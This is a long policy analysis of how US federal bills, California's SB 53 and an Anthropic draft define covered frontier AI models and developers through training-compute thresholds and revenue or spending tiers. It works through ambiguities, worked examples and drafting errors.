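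The bill also sets no minimum company size. A covered developer is any person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. If several universities trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations on a donated supercomputer and offered it for such use, they would have the same duties as Google. The fine is at least $1 million a day, so a court couldn't set a lower one for a small organization.

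The wording is less clear about training that happens in stages. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, sells it for six months, and then trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the bill has no rule for adding later training to the original run, so the company could argue that each run was below the threshold. "Was trained using" probably refers to the total, since the finished system depends on all of its training, but the ambiguity matters because the company could face a seven-figure daily fine.

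Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and usually more specialized set of examples, raises a different problem when someone other than the original developer does it. A hospital might download an openly available model that already exceeds the compute threshold and spend $5,000 adapting it to summarize patient records. If that is a substantial modification, the hospital is a covered developer, and the Secretary could ask it for the system's training data, most of which it has never had. The bill doesn't define "substantially", and it doesn't state whether the hospital's tiny share of the training compute matters.

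The definition is inconsistent about "computing power". The coverage test treats it as a quantity of operations, but a separate entry defines it as "processing power and other electronic resources" used to train, validate, deploy and run AI. Resources such as chips and electricity aren't a number of operations. The separate entry also includes running a model, which training compute leaves out.

Read together, the clauses could bring a model under the bill because it was popular. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that produced a trillion tokens a day would perform

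2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations a day,

and would pass 10^26 in 500 days without any further training. A court would probably reject this reading, because the coverage test still requires that the operations went into training. The drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the separate definition, which the test doesn't need.

"System" is also broader than "model", because the bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A chatbot that passes each question to one of three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, is arguably one program trained with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer would answer that it had built three systems, each below the threshold.

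### The extra conditions in S. 5616

On December 19, 2024, nine months before S. 2938, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to review models before deployment. It had no realistic chance of passing because it was introduced 15 days before that Congress ended.

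A "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" under S. 5616 must meet three conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either a broadly capable, general-purpose model that can handle many kinds of task, or one whose intended output concerns a listed field: biology, chemistry, nuclear development, radioactive materials or cyber capabilities.
- It "is accessible to users in the United States".

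The second condition excludes the weather model that S. 2938 would cover. It keeps very few specialized models in the fields that worried the sponsors, because those models must still pass the compute threshold. ESM3, a protein model that the startup EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. Biden's executive order set a second threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and ESM3 would have been well above it. S. 5616 adopted the order's main threshold but not the lower one, although biological weapons are among the first dangers listed in the bill's findings.

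The third condition fits awkwardly with the office's main task, because an unreleased model may have no American users and so may not be "covered" when the office is supposed to review it. But the bill's definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to start a training run, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover models earlier. They could have done so by writing "accessible or intended to be accessible".

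S. 5616 also has no company-size condition in its definitions, even though its opening section says that new requirements should not bar new entrants. It is stricter than S. 2938 on fine-tuning, because a person who "fine-tunes" a covered model is a developer even if the change is not substantial. The hospital in the earlier example would clearly qualify.

The bill covers data centers as well as models. A covered data center is a set of machines in one place that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. This definition also follows the executive order. Such a facility would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed. A regulator that knows where these facilities are has some idea of who can train a covered model.

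### The California formula

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same number in a more careful definition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, the same day that Hawley introduced S. 2938, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.) Under this rule, the later improvement to the 9 × 10^25 model in the earlier example clearly puts it above the threshold.

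The law also leaves out people who modify someone else's model with little computing power of their own, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough to meet the threshold. A hospital that has used almost none, for example, has no duties under the law.

This protection creates a gap. If a startup took Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and trained it with another 7 × 10^25, the resulting model would have a total of 1.08 × 10^26 and be a frontier model. But neither company would appear to be a frontier developer of it, because each used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have partly closed this gap by treating anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model.

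The main federal drafts of 2026 adopted California's series of terms. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June as roughly covering labs that train models above 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same thresholds SB 53 uses for a "large frontier developer". The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has the same progression from foundation model to frontier model to frontier developer. Its stray reference to a "subsection (l)" was probably also borrowed from SB 53, which letters its definitions and, in defining a frontier developer, refers to the paragraph that contains the compute threshold.

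The closest match is in a bill that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, drafted and circulated in Congress in the fall of 2026. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the bill also defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a compute threshold, and also counts compute from both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification". The main difference is the threshold, which is 10^25.

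| Text | Compute line | Other conditions on the model | Later training | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (Dec. 2024) | 10^26 | General-purpose, or designed for listed dangerous fields; accessible to U.S. users | No counting rule; anyone who fine-tunes a covered model is a developer | No condition in the definitions |
| S. 2938 (Sept. 2025) | 10^26 | None | No counting rule; anyone who substantially modifies a covered system is a developer | No condition |
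| SB 53, California (Sept. 2025) | 10^26 | Foundation model | Counts toward the total | Upper tier above $500 million in revenue |
| Anthropic's draft (Sept. 2026) | 10^25 | Foundation model | Counts toward the total | Two tiers, with a $500 million revenue test |

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's draft bill became public on October 16, when Politico published it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The 37-page draft lists no sponsor or bill number and never mentions Anthropic, and its findings section is empty. But the company did not deny writing it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement that the text translated the company's existing policy ideas into legislative language (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

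Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework imposes duties only on developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that this would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

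David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the compute threshold the day after the leak. In a post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he argued on November 30 that compliance would cost small firms relatively more than large laboratories, which could give the laboratories an advantage.

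The price of a training run partly supports this argument. A company that rents H100 chips at $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their maximum speed would pay about $140 million for 10^26 operations and about $14 million for 10^25, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A startup that has raised a few hundred million dollars can afford the smaller run. Each new generation of chips lowers the price, and the definitions count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 4-bit operation is much cheaper. A fixed threshold therefore applies to smaller companies every year.

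Anthropic responded by pointing to the revenue test. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED before the leak, when the company was promoting similar rules in the states. WIRED doubted this because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars and a few promising startups could plausibly qualify. But a startup that spends $1 billion a year on research is not a small business in the usual sense and could presumably pay for an outside evaluation.

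*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* accepts that the threshold spares small labs, but objects that it creates a "permissioned frontier", in which a company can experiment freely until it becomes a serious competitor and then needs the kind of safety apparatus that established labs already have. Any rule that applies only to the most advanced developers has this drawback. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how dangerous the models are, which a compute threshold can't determine.

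Sacks's complaint is mostly wrong about the June framework, which would impose nothing on a company with a 10^25 model, $40 million in revenue and a modest research budget. It is more plausible about the leaked bill. According to Rijo, the bill has two tiers and defines a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. That definition sets no minimum revenue. In Rijo's summary, the requirements for safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluations apply to the biggest laboratories, so the effect on a startup depends on how much the bill requires of the lower tier.

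Who counts as a frontier developer also depends on whether the drafters kept California's rule about a developer's own computing power. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, was trained with almost four times 10^25 operations. If a startup spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it, the original training run still counts toward the new model's total. Without the California rule, that startup and thousands of others could be frontier developers. Under the rule, a company would qualify only if it spent something like $14 million on computing itself.

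Anthropic shifted its position in response to critics who wanted a stronger bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators would need no license and that the government would struggle to block a dangerous model. In the reply that Mowshowitz quoted, Cimino promised clearer wording on preemption and said it was probably time to reconsider how much harm the bill requires for a risk to count as catastrophic. He offered no change to the compute threshold. Sacks was still arguing against 10^25 six weeks later, and Anthropic had apparently published no revised coverage test by early December.

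### How many models each line covers

Claims that a threshold covers "most of Silicon Valley" or only five companies can be partly checked by counting the models and developers above it. In June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations from 12 developers. The developers included Mistral, a French startup, so the lower threshold already covered some companies that few people would call giants. Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok 4, released the following month, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

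In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. They projected how much computation the industry would use for training and how developers would divide it among large and small models. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of covered models. Three hundred models would be a lot for a regulator to examine, but a law covering them would still exclude most Silicon Valley companies unless it also counted everyone who fine-tunes one of the models.

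Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models above each fixed threshold to grow every year, which would make the thresholds less selective over time. When they instead counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, they forecast a steady 14 to 16 a year. With leading models at about 10^27, such a rule would now set the threshold at about 10^26, coincidentally the figure in the bills, and would raise it as the largest run grew.

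A moving compute threshold would be hard to apply, because whether a company's model exceeded it could depend on what a competitor had trained the month before, and competitors rarely publish their compute totals. A regulator could announce a threshold once a year, but Congress would have to give it that power.

### Why legislators use compute

Bills use training compute as a proxy for risk because it is related to capability and because a company knows it early. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, and developers choose the model size and the amount of data before training starts. A company can therefore tell in advance whether it will need a safety plan.

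Compute is also easy to check. The developer has engineering logs, the data center has records of which chips ran and for how long, and a cloud provider has invoices. To hide a run of 10^26 operations, a company would have to falsify several sets of records, some of them held by other firms. Because such runs are expensive, nearly all academic researchers and small software companies fall below the threshold and don't have to file anything.

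Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds on roughly these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. They argued that crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination of a model, and that the results should determine which precautions it needs. S. 2938 partly fits this approach, since it sends models above its threshold to a testing program. Sara Hooker was much more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so governments would be regulating the wrong models.

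The two positions are partly compatible. A compute threshold works as a filter if nearly all dangerous models are above it, even if many harmless ones are too, so Heim and Koessler can accept that some models above 10^26 pose little risk. Hooker's argument is a stronger objection if models below the threshold can be as dangerous as those above it, because the filter would not flag them for review.

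### Gains in efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. Using data on language models released between 2012 and 2023, researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range was wide, from five to 14 months.

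If the compute needed for a given capability had kept halving every eight months after the executive order, it would have halved four and a half times in three years. A model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have needed about 4 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below even Anthropic's threshold. It would have needed 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast end. A 10^25 threshold would still cover a model as capable as those the order targeted if progress were at the slow end, but a 10^26 threshold would miss it in all three cases.

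Those rates may not hold for small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested individual innovations in small-scale experiments and could explain only a small part of the measured gains. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that small models had progressed far more slowly than earlier work assumed. If so, a laboratory with a large budget benefits more from new algorithms than a small group does, and models that are cheap to train may gain dangerous abilities later than the eight-month rate implies.

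As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold covers more unremarkable models and misses more capable ones. Sponsors are aware of this, and S. 2938 calls on the Secretary of Energy for strategies that account for improvements in "algorithmic efficiency". Anthropic concedes in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, in which case a capability threshold might make sense. Lowering the compute threshold would keep capable models covered for longer, but it would also cover more ordinary ones.

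### Reinforcement learning, distillation and use

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that fell well below the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters per token, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It then trained V3 further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. One resulting version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult high school mathematics competition. The extra training took about 101,000 chip hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million used for V3, so the total remained about one-thirtieth of 10^26 operations and one-third of 10^25.

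Developers have since used far more computation for training after the initial run. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for initial training. A rule like California's, which counts later training, helps here because excluding that training could halve the total.

The rule still leaves some questions about what to count. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, at about six. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters trains on 60 trillion tokens and then writes and learns from another 20 trillion:

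| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Initial training | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Learning from its own answers | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Writing the answers | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.04 × 10^26 |

Without the writing stage, the model's total is 9.6 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes that stage. S. 2938 is less clear on this point, partly because its definition of computing power is confused.

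Computation is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger model's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The small model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. Much of its skill came from the computation used to train R1, which would not normally be included in the small model's total. If a law did count that computation, anyone who trained a small program on a few thousand chatbot answers might have to include the chatbot's entire training run.

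The large model remains covered, so the law can at least require its developer to guard against copying. Anthropic proposes that covered developers monitor for unauthorized distillation and report it. That would do little about a foreign developer that distills its own model and publishes the result, or about an American developer that does the same with a large model under the threshold.

The training compute total excludes computation done when the model is used. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and often do better when they can write more. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, within the test's cost limit. It scored 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computation. The parameters and training compute were the same in both tests. A user who spends more on computation than the developer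 did in testing could therefore get abilities from a model that the developer hadn't seen. If anyone can download the model, the extra computation may take place on machines the developer knows nothing about.

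## Company size as a test of who is a frontier developer

Training compute leaves out much of what makes a model capable, including the experiments behind its design and the computation it uses to answer questions. Most of that work costs money, so the sponsors of several recent bills have added tests of a developer's revenue or spending. These tests also protect small firms, since a startup with $10 million in revenue falls below a $500 million threshold even if it can afford a training run above the compute threshold.

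The FRONTIER Act's sponsors emphasize protecting small firms. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued that Congress should concentrate on a handful of companies rather than regulate every developer the same way.

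### The case for regulating the developer

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as organizations, rather than particular models or uses, and that a company's characteristics should be the main test.

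Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that compute is a poor proxy for danger and will get harder to count. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the lost work counts. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, they also have to decide whether the second model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but in too many ways, and that different states might choose different answers.

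Their other main argument is that many risks come from how a company operates. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety decisions. None of these failures is a property of a model. Risks can also come from combining models. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but contains no information about biological weapons, and a weaker one that contains dangerous information about them. Together they could pose a threat that neither poses alone, and regulators could miss it if the law had them examine each model separately.

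The paper compares banks with drug companies. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so American law regulates many financial firms themselves, with rules that vary by size. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered AI developers more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring.

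Regulating the company also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers often adjust a model's weights, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models, so a law that requires a report on each new model needs a rule for which changes make a model new. A law that regulates the company could instead require it to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capability it has found in any of its systems.

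The paper's sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected such a threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The record since 2023 mostly supports them. xAI, founded in 2023, reached the frontier in about two years, but it spent billions of dollars to get there and would have exceeded the threshold.

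### Objections to a company test

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that other areas of law already deal with this. Banking rules group companies under common control, and labor law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer. They also thought evasion would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

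They found it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a model that costs $20 million could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that applied only above $1 billion would not cover it. They argued that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, but admitted they had no very good answer for the rest. Caputo (2025) wrote that regulators could concentrate on large companies, which can best bear the burden, as long as progress came from ever larger initial training runs. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending, which would weaken the link between a company's size and the danger of its models.

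A company test still requires a definition of the technology. Under the sample wording, only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, counts. That wording is as open to dispute as most definitions of a frontier model. The dispute would matter little to OpenAI, whose spending is far above $1 billion on any reading, but a carmaker with a $3 billion self-driving program would have to determine whether its software is general enough to count.

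Ball and Ramakrishnan also discussed combining the two approaches, for example by covering a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spends at least a certain amount each year. They called mixed designs a sensible intermediate step but noted that such designs keep some weaknesses of the model test. The FRONTIER Act has one such weakness, because a company that spent $20 billion on dozens of models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, would not be a frontier developer.

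### The revenue tests in the June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. For a large frontier developer, the revenue threshold is $500 million. Both amounts include the revenue of affiliates, which are companies with certain ownership ties to the developer.

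The $500 million threshold matches California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier AI laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of a large frontier developer largely agreed with theirs. The federal draft adds the $50 million threshold, whereas SB 53 has no revenue condition for its lower tier. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue and a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer in California but would not be one under the draft. If the federal law also displaced California's, the laboratory might have no duties as a frontier developer anywhere.

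Tests based only on revenue have two further drawbacks. They take effect late, since a laboratory that launched its first product in January and earned $600 million by December wouldn't become a large frontier developer until the following January. They also count revenue unrelated to AI. If a supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales owned a small laboratory that trained one frontier model, the chain's sales would put the laboratory in the upper tier.

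Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits twice a year under the draft.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Trahan said in the announcement of the FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption of state law and sharpened the auditing and reporting provisions in response to feedback on the June draft. The sponsors also rewrote the company tests. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops the revenue condition for the lowest tier, adds a spending condition to the upper tiers, and creates a third tier.

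| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for an independent audit every year; register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
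| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed assessor, give it access to unredacted records, and undergo an assessment at least every six months |

Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The government could order a developer in any tier to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, rising to as much as $10 million a day for violating an emergency order.

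The transparency report covers practical matters, such as a model's release date, languages, intended use and restrictions. It must also include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its risk plan. But only large and very large developers need a risk plan, so a developer in the lowest tier could publish a complete report that contained no information about catastrophic risk.

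In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while in the licensed assessment, the assessor judges whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. If a company's plan calls for testing its models once a year for the ability to help with biological weapons, and the company does so, the auditor would find that it had complied. The assessor could still conclude that yearly testing is too infrequent for a company that releases a new model every two months.

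A developer's tier depends partly on its AI development spending over the previous 36 months, measured on the first day of every month. Suppose a company with enough revenue spends $20 million a month on AI development for two years and then $60 million a month. Its total spending would pass $1 billion during the 33rd month, and it would become a large frontier developer on the first day of the 34th. It would then have 90 days to publish its plan, register and hire an auditor, or longer if the law had been in force for less than nine months. Under the June draft, a change in its revenue could affect its tier only on January 1.

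The lower revenue threshold is now $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of the $500 million in the June draft and SB 53. The spending threshold of $1 billion averages $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. For most companies with a product on sale, spending would therefore determine whether they reached the large tier.

### What counts as AI spending

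The bill counts amounts "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". These would include researchers' salaries, rented computing, electricity for training runs and payments to outside testers. The list omits advertising and the cost of running a finished model for customers, which can be one of an AI company's largest expenses.

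The bill would count the full cost of chips used for training when a laboratory paid for them or became liable to pay, even if its accounts spread that cost over several years. For example, if a laboratory buys $1.2 billion worth of chips that it expects to last five years, its accounts would normally show a cost of about $240 million a year. Counting the full cost would prevent a company from using an accounting choice to stay below the threshold, but a single large purchase could also put a company in a higher tier for three years.

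The word "attributable" leaves more room for argument. If the laboratory splits the chips' time equally between training and answering customers' questions, presumably only about $600 million counts. But the bill has no rule for dividing shared costs, and the split may change from week to week. A laboratory close to the threshold could choose a method that favored it, such as dividing the cost according to how it planned to use the chips when it bought them rather than how it later used them.

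"Artificial intelligence" has its broad statutory meaning here, so the spending does not have to be on frontier models. A carmaker that spent $12 billion on self-driving software would meet the upper spending condition, but it would have no duties if it had never trained a frontier model. If it trained a general-purpose assistant for its dashboards with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it would become a very large frontier developer, with the same duties as Google.

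### Which companies count as affiliates

The tests add up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't avoid them by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Suppose a laboratory has spent $200 million on AI over three years, and the retail group that controls it has spent $900 million on warehouse robots and product recommendations. Their combined spending is $1.1 billion, and the retailer's sales easily meet the revenue condition, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model.

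The bill's definition of an affiliate omits direct control. It covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary", whereas SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal wording would include a parent that owned the laboratory through a holding company but exclude one that owned it outright. Congress is unlikely to have a reason to treat direct ownership more leniently, and a court might well reject the literal reading, but adding the word "directly" would remove the doubt. The June draft has the same gap.

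The bill doesn't define "control" either. Owning most of a company's voting shares would normally qualify. It is less clear whether a large minority stake would, especially when the investor also supplies the laboratory's computing. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, for example, Microsoft held about 27% of it. This matters little for OpenAI, which is large enough on its own, but it could decide the tier of a small laboratory that depends on one wealthy investor.

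### A laboratory that spends $3 billion and earns nothing

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending condition to reach either upper tier. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, spends it all on research over three years, trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. Its spending is three times the lower threshold, but it has no revenue, so it is only a frontier developer and does not have to publish a risk plan, hire an auditor or register. If it kept the model for its own use instead of deploying it, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

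Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a similar real case. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to release no product before superintelligence.

The laboratory might meet the revenue condition by accident, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". If it received the $3 billion at the start and spent it evenly, it would hold an average of $1.5 billion over the three years. At 4% interest, that would earn

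$1.5 billion × 0.04 × 3 = $180 million,

more than three times the $50 million threshold. An accountant would usually list this as interest income, separate from revenue. But tax law often includes interest in "gross receipts", so the government could argue that the laboratory qualified.

Lawmakers usually include a revenue condition to spare companies that can't afford to comply. But a laboratory that has spent $1 billion can afford an audit whether or not it has customers, so the condition mainly exempts well-funded research laboratories that don't sell anything. Joining the conditions with "or", as Anthropic's June framework does, would close this gap. If the amounts stayed the same, however, the change would also cover any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue, no matter how little it spent.

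The table applies SB 53 and the two federal texts to five hypothetical laboratories, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| $40 million | $60 million | $400 million | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
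| $700 million | $1.2 billion | $800 million | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
| $3 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion | Large | Large | Large |
| $4 billion | $9 billion | $15 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

The July text therefore covers more companies than the June draft, but it moves the company in the third row down to the lowest tier. That company would not need a risk plan even if it had hundreds of millions of users, because it spent little on developing its models.

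### Which companies would fall in each tier

No public list assigns companies to the tiers, and few developers publish what they spend on AI development, but company statements and press reports are enough for a rough estimate.

| Company | Public figures | Likely tier | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | $350 billion in revenue and $49 billion in research spending in 2024 | Very large | The share spent on AI, though 7% a year would be enough |
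| OpenAI | About $13 billion in revenue in 2025; reported research spending of $6.7 billion in the first half of that year | Very large | Little |
| Anthropic | Revenue at a yearly rate of $14 billion in February 2026 | Very large | Exact development spending |
| SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026 | Musk's forecast of $15.5 billion in SpaceX revenue for 2025; xAI reportedly spending about $1 billion a month that year | Very large | How much of xAI's spending was for development |
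| Meta | $165 billion in revenue and $44 billion in research spending in 2024 | Very large | Training compute of its newest models |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Far above both revenue thresholds | Very large, if either has trained a frontier model | Training compute of their own models |
| Mistral | Raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | None, or one of the lower two | Whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations |
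| Safe Superintelligence | Raised about $3 billion by April 2025 | None, or frontier developer | Whether it has trained such a model |

Ownership can affect whether an AI developer meets the $5 billion revenue threshold. SpaceX bought xAI, for example, and all of the combined company's revenue counts toward the threshold, even though most of it comes from rockets and satellite internet service.

Chinese developers are harder to classify. The bill covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company that sells access to its models in the United States. Alibaba's revenue is far above $5 billion, but its spending on AI development and its total training compute are less clear. American officials would also have trouble auditing a company whose staff and records are in China.

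If these estimates are right, at least four companies would be in the highest tier when the law took effect, and the middle tier could be nearly empty. The thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion would then matter mainly for companies that reach the frontier later.

### References to subsections that don't exist

The missing "subsection (l)" in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer is one of several such errors. Clauses in the bill refer to six of its numbered definitions by letter:

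| Letter in the bill | Position in the alphabet | Definition with that number |
|---|---|---|
| (k) | 11 | Frontier developer |
| (l) | 12 | Frontier model |
| (o) | 15 | Large frontier developer |
| (p) | 16 | Material modification |
| (t) | 20 | Substantial modification |
| (v) | 22 | Very large frontier developer |

All six match the subject of the clause that cites them, so a switch from letters to numbers almost certainly caused the errors. The phrase "technical specifications" beside the reference to subsection (l) probably came from SB 53, but the letters follow the federal bill's own order.

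The broken reference to subsection (l) may also determine who counts as a frontier developer. The bill covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications in that subsection. This seems to require the entity itself to have used more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude a hospital that spent $5,000 fine-tuning someone else's model. The June draft lacked this wording, but its $50 million revenue condition excluded many small organizations. The July text has no revenue condition for the lowest tier, so the exemption of small organizations depends on the computing-power wording.

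The clauses that let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds also contain broken references. A company could argue that these clauses grant no power because the subsections they cite don't exist. It would probably lose, since courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake when the intended meaning is clear, but Congress could avoid the dispute by replacing the letters in the references with numbers.

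The errors are in the text dated July 22, 2026, the day before Obernolte introduced the bill. BillTrack50 (2026) lists an official print from August 5. Official prints normally reproduce a bill as its sponsor submitted it, so the errors are probably in that print too, unless the sponsors corrected them before the bill was introduced.

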